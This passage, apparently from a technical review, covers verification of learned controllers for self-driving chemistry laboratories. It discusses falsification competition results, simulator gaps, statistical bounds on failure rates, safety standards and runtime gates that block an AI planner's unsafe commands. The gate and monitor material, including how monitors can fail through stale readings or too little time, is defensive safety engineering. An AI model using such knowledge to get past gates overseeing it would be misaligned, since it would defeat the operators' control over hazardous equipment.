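ARCH-COMP is an annual competition between tools that check systems combining software with physical behaviour. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest falsification results. Eight tools took part, including ForeSee. Each made ten attempts to break each rule, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The models included a car's automatic transmission, a line of five cars, a pacemaker, and two systems controlled by neural networks.

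The organisers checked many of the reported violations with separate software but could not confirm all of them. Some of the unconfirmed ones came from FalCAuN, Waga's black-box checking tool, which ignores some of what happens between its sampling points.

The results below are for tests in which every tool had to use the same input format. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed in brackets by the average number of simulations in those attempts.

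| Rule | Random tests | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| After shifting into fourth gear, the car stays there for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (31) | 10 (40) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
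| The last two of five cars regularly keep their distance for 5 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 (523) | 8 (44) | No result |

CRLFal, new this year, uses reinforcement learning to choose the inputs. Its reward depends on how much the latest part of the trace contributed to a violation, so it gets feedback before the run ends. It did well on all four rules with only 100 simulations allowed per attempt.

GLLMPro, also new, gives the language model GPT-5 the rule, a description of the inputs, and the margins from earlier tests, and asks it to propose new tests. It found a violation of the speed rule on its first simulation in all ten attempts, while 15,000 random tests found none. Full throttle without braking is an obvious test for anyone who knows about cars, and the prompts kept the original signal names. The benchmark is also public, so GPT-5 may have seen it in training. On the fourth-gear rule, GLLMPro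 needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing. In a laboratory, such a tool might quickly suggest full dosing with the cooling off, but the fourth-gear result gives reason to doubt that it would do as well on faults that depend on timing.

Random testing did better than guided search on the engine rule. It found a violation in every attempt, while ARIsTEO's guided search succeeded in four. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximate model before checking its findings on the original, so its lower success rate could come from an inaccurate approximation, the mixed quantities, or both.

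Khandait and colleagues declare no winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others. Some tools also need time-consuming tuning for each experiment. ATheNA, for example, used hints that its developers wrote after reverse-engineering the models, which would be hard to do for an opaque controller.

### Learned controllers and robots

The competition included two neural-network controllers. One positioned a levitating magnet, and random testing found a violation of its rule in all ten attempts, after an average of 277 simulations. The other controlled a steam condenser, and none of the tools that tried this year found a violation of its rule. Neither controller ran a chemical reactor, though the condenser is closer to laboratory process equipment.

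A laboratory that trains its own controller can also save several versions during training, find scenarios that make the early ones fail, and test the controller it intends to use on those scenarios. According to the survey, earlier versions of a learned system fail more easily than the final version, but in related ways.

Search is also more practical than proof for controllers that use cameras, because it can vary the few numbers from which a simulator generates each image. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways this way, varying only the aircraft's approach angle and its distance from the runway. For a laboratory robot, the numbers could be the beaker's position, the fill level and the brightness of the lights. The simulator would still have to reproduce glare and transparent glass well enough for the results to apply to the real robot.

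Researchers have begun to build such tests for vision-language-action models. *FATE-VLA* (2026) proposes a way to generate tests that takes failures into account. *SafeManip* (2026) is a benchmark that evaluates robotic manipulation against safety rules about the order and timing of events. A falsification tool needs both generated scenarios and rules for judging what happens in them. Both projects are about robotic manipulation in general, so a chemistry laboratory would have to add its own rules for spills, incompatible reagents and hot vessels.

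### The simulator gap

The simulator gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves on real equipment. It can hide real violations and create false ones. With cooling at 75%, the simulated reactor peaked at 78.25 °C. If the real reaction releases 120 kJ/mol instead of the simulated 100, the same three minutes of dosing take the vessel to 81.25 °C, which breaks the rule. With cooling at 50%, the simulated reactor broke the rule at 80.5 °C. If the real vessel also loses 0.5 kJ/min to the surrounding air, it peaks at 79.75 °C and stays within the rule.

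The gap between simulation and reality is particularly hard to close in chemistry. Reaction rates in the simulator may come from measurements at only a few temperatures. A mixture can thicken as it reacts, which weakens stirring and heat transfer. Poor mixing can leave a hot spot away from the thermometer, and a simulator that assumes one temperature throughout the vessel cannot show it. Impurities can also start side reactions that the simulator omits.

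Searching can make a simulator's errors matter more. An optimiser looks for unusual conditions, where the simulator's equations have usually been checked least, so some of the worst failures it finds may be errors in the simulator. The search may also miss failures if the laboratory trained the controller in the same simulator, because the controller has adapted to the simulator's errors and the test repeats them.

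Testers can reduce both problems by treating doubtful constants as part of the scenario. If the heat of reaction could be 20% higher than the measured value, the search should vary it over that range, and would then find the violation at 75% cooling. Zhou and Matias's ten failed batches, in which both the heat of reaction and the heat transfer were off by 20%, show why testers should vary such constants together. Varying constants doesn't help when the simulator omits a reaction.

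### Replaying failures with harmless substitutes

A laboratory can check a simulated failure on real equipment without using the dangerous chemicals. For the example reactor, the vessel could contain an electric heater and half a litre of water, which has a heat capacity of about 2.1 kJ/K, close to the example's 2 kJ/K. The pump sends water into a waste bottle instead of the vessel, and software sets the heater's power according to the measured flow. At full dosing, the heater must supply 10 kJ/min, or about 167 W.

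The engineers replay the failure by warming the vessel to 70 °C, restricting the jacket to half its normal cooling, and letting the controller run. A separate switch cuts off the heater if the water gets too hot. If the water passes 80 °C, the fault does not depend on the simulator's model of the pump, jacket or thermometer. If it stays below 80 °C, the engineers can compare the simulated and real traces to find where the simulator was wrong, correct it, and search again. ARIsTEO runs a similar loop entirely in software, using false alarms to improve its approximate model.

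The same approach works for the robot arm, with plastic vials of dyed water and a foam copy of the instrument door. Work on RABIT, the rule checker for laboratory arms, also used both a simulator and a testbed.

Substitutes test the equipment and the controller's timing, but not the chemistry. In the water test, software still calculates the heat of reaction, so the test would not reveal that a value of 100 kJ/mol was wrong. Water also does not thicken, produce gas or build up as unreacted reagent. Calorimetry on a small sample of the real mixture can check the constants before anyone runs a full batch.

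### When a search finds nothing

If engineers reproduce a violation on real equipment, that proves the controller can break the rule, but a search that finds no violations proves much less because it may not have covered the situations where they occur.

In 2026, no tool found a violation of the steam condenser's rule, although one had been found the year before. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that a tool called FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK learns a simplified model of the system, calculates which states that model can reach, and tests the most dangerous path on the original. It did not take part in 2026, so that year's results alone could wrongly suggest that the neural network was safe.

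A search that finds no violations is more informative if testers report how much of the scenario space they covered or put a bound on the violations that remain. A thousand runs rule out large unsafe regions if they are spread evenly over the possible starting temperatures and cooling levels, but not if they are clustered around one suspicious scenario. If testers draw scenarios at random from a realistic distribution and find no violations, they can also use statistical methods to bound the failure rate. They cannot treat scenarios chosen by an optimiser as a random sample in this calculation.

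The competition also shows that such bounds need checking. Part-X, one of the methods in the tool Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of the scenario space breaks a rule and gives lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence. With a free choice of input format, both bounds for the steam condenser were zero, although FReaK had found violations in that setting. Both bounds were also zero for a rule about second gear with the fixed input format. Yet Part-X found violations of that rule in all ten attempts, and random testing found one after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that roughly 1% of scenarios violate it. The organisers do not analyse these figures in depth, so the cause is unclear, but a laboratory should not accept a bound of zero without testing the method that produced it.

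One way to test a search is to plant faults for it to find. A small program placed between the simulated controller and the process it controls could switch to full dosing whenever the starting temperature falls within a narrow range, with a different range in each trial. If the search finds 19 of 20 planted faults but no real ones, that is fair evidence that the controller has no faults of that size and type. If it finds only eight, the laboratory needs more simulation runs or a different algorithm. Planted faults test the search only inside the simulator, so they provide no evidence about violations that the simulator cannot reproduce.

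## Estimating how often a controller breaks a rule

A falsification tool searches for dangerous scenarios, so its runs can break a rule far more often than ordinary batches would. To estimate the ordinary rate, testers need each kind of scenario to occur as often in the test as it does in use. The simplest way is to draw scenarios at random from a model of normal operation and count the violations.

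### Runs without a violation

Suppose a controller breaks a rule in a fraction $p$ of batches, and the batches are independent. The chance that $n$ batches in a row are clean is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

A controller that breaks the rule in 1% of batches has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of completing 300 batches without a violation. A controller that breaks it more often has an even smaller chance. Completing 300 batches without a violation therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ batches without a violation, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives a 95% upper bound of $p \approx 3/n$. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

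The laboratory needs about 30,000 runs without a violation to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At four hours a run, this would take 13.7 years on one rig running continuously. A simulator that completes 1,000 runs a second would take 30 seconds, but the result is subject to the simulator gap.

The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the chance that this particular controller has a rate below 1%. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 direct controllers. If a laboratory trained that many and every one broke a rule in 1% of batches, about 14 would still complete 300 clean runs. Picking one of those 14 and reporting its clean record would be misleading, so the laboratory should test its chosen controller again on new scenarios.

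One violation in 300 runs weakens the bound considerably. The chance of at most one violation is

$$(1-p)^{300} + 300\,p\,(1-p)^{299},$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1.6%. The best single estimate of the rate is 1/300, or 0.33%, but the laboratory can no longer rule out 1%. To do that with one violation, it would have needed 473 runs.

Testers can't decide to extend a test after seeing a violation and still claim 95% confidence. Suppose they accept a controller after 300 clean runs, but otherwise continue to 473 runs and accept it if there was only one violation. A controller with a true violation rate of 1% then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%. Testers should fix the number of runs and the acceptance rule in advance.

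### What the count assumes

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that each scenario occurs as often in the runs as it will in use, and that the controller does not change.

Runs can share a cause of failure. Suppose a laboratory performs its 300 runs with 30 bottles of reagent, using each bottle ten times, and an impure bottle makes all ten of its runs fail. The test has then sampled only 30 bottles, so the upper bound is about 9.5% rather than 1%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected reliability claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious calculations for tests whose results may be dependent.

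Memory causes a related problem. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) describe a program with a 16-bit counter that works correctly 65,535 times and fails the next time, when the counter returns to zero. Another of their example programs mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

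They conclude that statistical models of software failure usually assume, wrongly, that every run has the same chance of success. The usual defence is that certain inputs always cause the software to fail, but nobody knows when those inputs will arrive, so failures look random. This is reasonable for a controller that starts each batch with its memory cleared. If a language model carries its notes from one batch to the next, the laboratory should count a whole series of batches as one run. Three hundred separate four-hour tests provide little evidence of how such a controller will behave in its third month.

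A new reagent changes the scenarios. If the 300 clean runs all used the old reagent and the laboratory plans to use a new one in 10% of future batches, the runs limit the violation rate for the other 90% but provide no limit for the new reagent. The overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Unless a chemist can show that the two reagents behave alike, the old runs don't count toward the number of clean runs for the new one.

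Retraining produces a new controller, so the count also restarts then. Daniels and Tudor apply this to any software change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data, and they also require the hardware and pattern of use to stay the same. A laboratory using a commercial language model may not know when to restart the count.

Restarting the count of clean runs after a failure can be too lenient. Salako and Muhammad report a calculation by Littlewood and Wright for a program that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is considered equally likely before testing, the program needs 4,602 clean runs. With one failure, it needs 9,229 runs in total. The failure must have occurred within the first 4,602 runs, so keeping it in the record leaves at least 4,627 still to do, while fixing the fault and restarting requires only 4,602.

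Keeping all the runs from before a fix is cautious if the fix made the program no worse. But retraining a neural network can introduce new violations, so its earlier clean runs may not be evidence about the retrained one. The cautious choice is then to keep the failures and drop the clean runs.

### Importance sampling

When violations are rare, plain random testing is slow even in a simulator. Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then weights the violations to correct for this. If condition $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in use and $q(x)$ in the test, each violation under that condition counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1.

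In the example reactor, whose figures are all illustrative, the most likely failure combined cooling at 75% with a pump delivering 20% too much. Each fault occurs in one batch in 20, so both occur together in one batch in 400. In 400 plain runs, testers would expect one such violation but have a 37% chance of seeing none.

Suppose they raise each fault's probability to one half. The two then coincide in a quarter of the runs, so 400 runs produce about 100 violations. Each fault is ten times as common as in use, which means each violation counts as 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. The estimate is

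$$\frac{100 \times 0.01}{400} = 0.0025,$$

or one in 400, which is correct. Its standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 53,000 runs to do as well.

The method can also give a precise but wrong estimate. If the testers use only full cooling and 75% cooling, they miss the violations caused by 50% cooling, which occurs in one batch in 1,000. The true violation rate is then 0.0035, or about one in 286, but the estimate is still one in 400 with the same small standard error. To avoid this, the test must give every possible condition some chance of occurring.

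The correction also depends on knowing how common each fault is. If the pump error actually occurs in one batch in ten, violations from the combined faults are twice as common as estimated, and more runs will not reveal the mistake.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

Importance sampling works best when testers already know which conditions cause violations. Bayesian Safety Validation finds these conditions during the test, choosing scenarios as described in the previous section. Moss and colleagues use its Gaussian process as a surrogate model, a fast substitute for the simulator, to predict whether any given scenario will end in failure.

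For a system that always responds the same way, the program then evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 scenarios. It adds up the probabilities of the scenarios in which the surrogate predicts failure and divides by the total probability of the grid. This takes 250,000 predictions, which need little compute, and fewer than a thousand runs of the real simulator. For systems that respond randomly, the program instead applies importance weights to the observed results.

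The team first tried the method on three mathematical functions with known failure probabilities. The first imitated the failure pattern of an aircraft runway detector, the second had two separate failure regions, and the third had three. The estimates settled in fewer than 1,000 runs on all three functions, and in closer to 100 on two of them. Plain sampling had larger errors even with up to 252,500 runs per trial, and it produced no estimate for the first function.

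The choice of scenarios accounted for much of the improvement. After 999 runs, the method's errors on the three functions were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% of the true values. When the team fitted the same surrogate to evenly spread or uniformly random scenarios, the errors were 17–58% on the first two functions and 0.3–10% on the third.

Moss and colleagues also tested a simulated agent that has to locate itself from noisy observations. In the rare-failure version, 100,000 plain runs gave a failure rate of about 4 in 10,000. Their method made about 9% of its runs fail and reached a stable estimate with fewer runs.

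On the runway detector, the method found 571 failures in 999 runs and estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. At that rate, plain sampling would have found about six. Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so this result shows that the method finds failures efficiently but not that its estimate is accurate.

All of these systems had only one or two inputs. A laboratory with ten factors would need another way to sample the surrogate, because a grid with 500 levels per factor would have about 10²⁷ points. The surrogate can also miss a whole region of failures. In a test with 90 runs on the function with two regions, the full method had an error of 4%, but a version that only refined the boundaries already found had an error of 94%. A batch of plain random runs can help check the estimate. If the method estimates 0.58%, a thousand plain runs should produce about six violations,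 and twenty would show that something is wrong.

### Guarantees from samples

Conformal prediction uses past runs to set a limit for the next one. Suppose a laboratory records the peak temperatures of 99 batches and sorts them from lowest to highest. If the next batch is run under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th of the 99 recorded peaks. If the 95th peak was 76 °C, the limit is 76 °C.

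The calculation requires no knowledge of the controller or the chemistry, so it suits black-box controllers as well as the large networks to which NNV applies it.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 batches that the laboratory might have recorded. In about one set in 20, the limit will be so low that fewer than 91% of future batches will stay within it. The 95% is also an average over types of batch. If 10% of batches start hot and half of those exceed the limit, while all the others stay within it, the overall figure is still 95%.

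Using the limit to choose which batches to run can weaken it further. Suppose a program predicts each batch's peak temperature, and past errors show that the true peak is at most 2.5 K above the prediction in 95% of batches. The laboratory runs a batch only if its predicted peak is 77.5 °C or lower. At most 5% of all proposed batches can then both run and exceed 80 °C. But if only half of the proposed batches run, up to 10% of those could exceed 80 °C.

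When engineers use sampled scenarios to choose a setting, the scenario approach bounds how often that setting will break the rule. For the example reactor, they could simulate 299 random combinations of heat of reaction and cooling capacity, find the highest constant dosing rate that keeps the reactor below 80 °C in each, and adopt the lowest of those rates. If slower dosing is always safer, they can claim with 95% confidence that the chosen rate will break the rule in less than 1% of new scenarios. The calculation is the same as for 300 clean runs.

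A design with more adjustable settings requires more scenarios, because it can fit the sample closely and still fail elsewhere. Two settings need 473 scenarios for the same guarantee, and 14, the number in Brandner and Lucia's recipe, need about 2,060. These figures apply to convex problems, in which a blend of two safe designs is also safe, and reactor recipes may not have that property. Later versions of the theory do not require convexity, and they use the number of sampled scenarios that determined the design.

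A neural network has thousands of weights or more, so applying the formula to its training would be impractical even if the problem were convex. Testing the controller on 299 new scenarios after training is easier. These scenarios weren't used to choose the weights, so the number of weights doesn't affect how many scenarios are needed.

Both methods assume that future batches resemble the sample, so they fail if conditions change. If no type of batch becomes more than four times as common as in the sample, a 1% violation rate can rise to at most 4%. But there is no such limit if a type of batch appears that was not in the sample, such as one with a new reagent. Self-driving laboratories cause this kind of shift because they use earlier results to choose later experiments. A guarantee based on their first hundred batches may not apply to the next hundred, even if nobody has changed the equipment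 or the controller.

### Target rates and "proven in use"

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets target failure rates for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, at four safety integrity levels (SILs). The targets are per demand (each time the system has to act) for systems that act only occasionally, such as interlocks, and per hour for systems that act frequently or continuously.

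Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands from the 2010 edition and the failure-free history that an advisory annex gives for each level. The histories below are for 95% confidence.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
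| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The histories come from applying the same rule of three to the strict end of each band. A controller that continuously sets dosing and cooling belongs in the hourly columns. Three hundred clean four-hour runs total 1,200 hours, which puts its failure rate below 3/1,200, or 0.0025 per hour. That bound is 250 times the most lenient limit for SIL 1. Lowering it to even that limit would take 300,000 clean hours, or 34 years on one rig.

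A laboratory may also hope to rely on equipment that has already worked well elsewhere, which the standard calls "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the requirements as very demanding. The user needs records of operating hours and firmware revisions, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. The user also needs evidence about the manufacturer's quality management, and proof that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one. Someone has to assess the data and review them regularly. A supplier can do the assessment, but the user remains responsible.

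Even with a good record, the user must still meet the rules on hardware architecture, calculate the rate of dangerous random hardware failures, and show how the system behaves when it detects a fault, according to Omron, a maker of automation equipment. For existing software, an IEC specification (2016) covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Learned controllers in self-driving laboratories would have difficulty meeting these conditions. Each retraining effectively creates a new revision, and each new reaction may mean the application is no longer comparable. A controller that repeats one established process with fixed weights is more likely to meet the conditions.

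IEC is also revising the standard. IEC (2026) lists a third edition of the part containing the advisory annex, with new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use". Voting on it closes on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), the companion part on software includes the 2016 requirements for reused software and extends them to the two higher levels. The general part clarifies how its scope treats artificial intelligence, according to a notice from IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

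### The limits of testing for very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that testing cannot establish the failure rates expected of systems such as aircraft controls. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

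Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could reach the target faster by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

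They allow one exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but can be run quickly in testing. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need about 1.3 years of testing. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check every answer.

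A simulated reactor could qualify, because a four-hour batch may take a millisecond to simulate and software can check the formal rules automatically. At 1,000 batches a second, a controller with Butler and Finelli's target failure rate would fail about once a month on average. But the result would apply only to the simulated plant, and no chemist could claim that a reactor model is accurate to one part in a billion.

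Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Daniels and Tudor summarise it as the impossibility of confirming that software has reached an ultra-high numerical level of dependability. A Bayesian calculation illustrates the difficulty. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next $m$ runs are clean, after $k$ clean runs, is

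$$\frac{k+1}{k+m+1}.$$

After 300 clean runs, the chance that the next 301 are also clean is one half. To be very confident about a long period of use, the laboratory must test the controller for much longer than that period. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

The calculation depends on the starting belief, and engineers rarely think that every failure rate is equally likely. They may have proofs about parts of the program, or know that it has worked well elsewhere. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. They state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method calculates the worst result consistent with those beliefs and the test data.

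Suppose an engineer is 50% sure that a controller never breaks a given rule, and assumes nothing about how often it breaks the rule otherwise. After 300 test runs without a violation, the chance that the next 300 batches will also have none is at least 83%. This minimum assumes the worst case, in which a controller that does break the rule does so about once in 340 batches, so it could easily pass 300 test runs and then fail. The minimum is 97% if the engineer starts out 90% sure, and 48% if the engineer starts out 10% sure.

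Salako and Muhammad show that if the engineer's only stated belief is a probability of perfection, a single violation drops the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many clean runs there are. The violation rules out perfection, and the engineer has stated no other belief that rules out a very unreliable controller. To avoid this, the engineer needs to state at least two more beliefs, such as a probability that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 and a probability that it is below one in 100.

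Conservative assumptions can also make the test much longer. The program that needed 4,602 clean runs when every failure rate was assumed equally likely needs 46,861 under one of Salako and Muhammad's conservative calculations. That calculation keeps only two probabilities from the starting belief, the probability that the failure rate is below one in a million and the probability that it is between one in a million and one in 10,000. At four hours a run, the test would take 21.4 years instead of 2.1.

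The method therefore only partly answers the objection from 1993. Salako and Muhammad accept that claims of very high reliability need starting beliefs that strongly influence the result, and that someone has to justify those beliefs. For conventional software, they mention detailed analysis of blocks of code and the quality of the development process as evidence for such beliefs. Neither provides much evidence about an opaque neural network. Fifty clean batches, or a fluent explanation from a language model, would be a poor reason to be 90% sure that the network never breaks a rule. A closed-loop proof would be a better reason, but only as far as the chemists trust its model of the plant.

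An engineer has a stronger case for a short, readable interlock program, so pairing one with the controller may be another way to reach low failure rates. If tests show that the controller exceeds its limit in fewer than 1% of batches and that the interlock fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, both at 95% confidence, the two should fail together in fewer than one batch in 100,000. The chance that both bounds hold is at least 90%. This approach takes about 3,300 runs instead of 300,000, and many of the interlock tests may last only seconds.

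Multiplying the failure probabilities of the controller and the interlock is valid only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli reject that assumption for separately written versions of the same program, because no experiment can confirm it at very low failure rates. In a 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor describe, independently written programs failed together substantially more often than expected. A neural network and an interlock with simple hardware and its own thermometer have less in common than two programs written to the same specification. But if the controller and interlock share a thermometer, one stuck reading can defeat both.

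## Runtime monitors that block unsafe commands

An opaque controller does not have to be reliable on its own if a runtime monitor blocks its unsafe commands. The monitor can fail if its information is inaccurate or if it has too little time to act.

### One command through a gate

Suppose the example reactor, whose figures are all illustrative, is at 70 °C with the stirrer running, full cooling and no unreacted reagent. The learned controller sends the command "dose at 0.10 mol/min".

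1. The gate intercepts the command. The pump accepts instructions only from the gate, so the controller cannot go around it.
2. The gate reads the temperature, the stirrer speed and the cooling, and checks how old each reading is.
3. It checks the rules. The stirrer is running, so rule 2 allows dosing, and the temperature is 10 K below the limit in rule 1.
4. It passes the command. It would have blocked the command if the stirrer had been off, and it might have lowered the dosing rate if the vessel had been hotter.
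5. It compares the result with what it expected. If the reagent reacts at once, the vessel should warm by 1 K in the first 30 seconds. If the reaction has not started, the vessel will cool by 1.5 K instead.

The last step can catch a danger that the rule check misses. A falling temperature satisfies rule 1, but after 30 seconds the vessel contains 0.05 mol of unreacted reagent, which can still heat it by 2.5 K. The gate should stop dosing until the reaction starts.

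Another program might close an instrument door just after the gate has found it open. To prevent this, the gate can lock the door, that is, reserve it for the arm until the movement finishes. This lock does not stop a person from pushing the door shut, so the gate still has to monitor the door sensor.

If the pump is told to add 0.10 mol and its confirmation never arrives, resending the command could add another 0.10 mol, enough to heat the vessel by a further 5 K. Zhang and colleagues attach a unique key to each command so that software can recognise a repeat.

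### When a formula about the future is undecided

The rule "the temperature stays at or below 80 °C for the next ten minutes" is still neither true nor false after four minutes of readings below 80 °C. A reading of 81 °C would make it false immediately, but it cannot become true until the ten minutes are over. The rule "the door closes within 30 seconds" becomes true as soon as the door closes, but it cannot become false until the 30 seconds have passed.

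A monitor therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided". Zhang and colleagues use it for any formula whose time window is still open. Their gate may use predicted measurements as extra information, but not as proof that the rule will hold.

In their design, the gate calculates the margin from the readings so far and intervenes when the margin falls below a fixed threshold. If engineers divide the temperature margin by 5 K and set the threshold at 0.2, the gate intervenes above 79 °C. This may be too late, because if cooling fails during full dosing, the vessel warms by 5 K/min and goes from 79 °C to the 80 °C limit in 12 seconds. A pump that takes 10 seconds to stop leaves two seconds for the rest of the response.

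The gate can check a limit on the cooling-failure temperature $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ from current estimates, without waiting to see how the reaction proceeds.

### Shields, Simplex and control barrier functions

Engineers have several ways to decide which commands a gate should pass.

A shield uses a finite model of the equipment. Before the run, software works backwards from the forbidden states to find the states from which a violation may become unavoidable. During the run, the shield blocks any command that could lead to one of those states. Suppose a robot must recap an open vial of solvent within 60 seconds, and capping takes 20 seconds. A precondition for opening the vial might only check that the capping machine works. A shield would also block the command to open the vial if the machine will be busy for more than 40 seconds, because capping would finish too late.

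The Simplex design pairs the learned controller with a simple backup controller that engineers can analyse. A decision module switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe. In the example reactor, the backup could stop the pump, keep the stirrer running and apply full cooling. The gate proved safe earlier gives a switching point of $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ = 78.3 °C, above which the backup has to take over. The learned controller should regain control only at a lower value, such as 75 °C, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate every few seconds.

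A control barrier function suits quantities that change continuously. It is a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The gate allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the plant never crosses it. *Safe-SDL* combines this condition with an optimisation that finds the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested. If the request already satisfies the condition, the gate leaves it unchanged.

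| Design | What engineers must supply | Response to an unsafe command | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model of the equipment and of possible faults | Blocks it or substitutes a safe one | The number of states grows quickly, and temperatures have to fit into bands |
| Simplex | A backup controller and a switching limit | Hands control to the backup | Switching early interrupts harmless experiments, and switching late leaves too little time |
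| Control barrier function | Equations for how commands affect the plant | Changes it as little as possible | The equations may be wrong, or several limits may leave no permitted command |

A laboratory can combine these designs, for example by using a shield for doors and vials, a barrier function for dosing, and a Simplex backup for when the barrier function permits no command.

### A dosing filter for the example reactor

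For rule 1, the natural barrier function is the distance from the limit, $h = 80 - T$. If the reagent reacts immediately and cooling is full, the heat balance gives

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 50u - 3 ,$$

where $u$ is the dosing rate in mol/min. Since $h$ falls exactly as fast as $T$ rises, the barrier condition becomes $50u - 3 \le \gamma(80 - T)$. Choosing $\gamma = 0.5$ per minute and solving for $u$ gives

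$$u \le \frac{3 + 0.5\,(80 - T)}{50} .$$

| Temperature | Highest permitted dosing rate | Warming at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 76 °C | 0.10 mol/min | 2 K/min |
| 78 °C | 0.08 mol/min | 1 K/min |
| 79 °C | 0.07 mol/min | 0.5 K/min |
| 80 °C | 0.06 mol/min | 0 K/min |

The filter therefore reduces a request for 0.10 mol/min at 78 °C to 0.08 mol/min. Below 76 °C the filter changes nothing, because the pump cannot exceed 0.10 mol/min. If the controller keeps requesting full dosing above 76 °C, the gap to 80 °C halves about every 1.4 minutes and never reaches zero.

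This filter enforces only rule 1. Rule 3 forbids continued dosing at 78 °C, so engineers who wanted to run closer to 80 °C would have to relax rule 3 and trust the filter's assumptions.

The filter relies on full cooling and an accurate thermometer. If the jacket removes only 3 kJ/min, the filter still permits 0.06 mol/min at 80 °C, and the vessel warms until it settles at 83 °C. Replacing the 3 in the formula with half the measured rate of heat removal can prevent this. If the thermometer reads 2 K too low, the filter lets the vessel approach 82 °C.

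The filter also assumes that the reagent reacts immediately. Using $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ instead of $T$ removes this assumption, because $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ does not depend on the reaction rate, but the gate then has to estimate how much reagent remains unreacted. A vessel at 70 °C with 0.16 mol of unreacted reagent has the same dosing limit as one at 78 °C with none.

### Gates designed for self-driving laboratories

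*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, divides the laboratory's software into three layers. AI models in the cloud plan the experiments. Below them, a "safety kernel" allows or blocks each operation. At the bottom, dedicated hardware with verified firmware applies the barrier functions, so the last software check still runs if the kernel makes a mistake.

The kernel treats each operation as a transaction, a database term for a group of steps that either finishes completely or does not count. It logs the request, locks the equipment and records the sensor readings. It then simulates the operation and checks the results against the limits before sending anything to the hardware. After the hardware runs, the kernel confirms that the equipment reached the intended state. The simulation covers the whole path to the target, because a batch that ends safely at 60 °C may pass through 85 °C on the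 way.

The paper illustrates this with a planner's command to inject all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the kernel rejects the command and prompts the planner to add the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel accepts. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but gives no measurements from the batch and leaves deployment results to later versions, so the example doesn't show how often the design works as intended.

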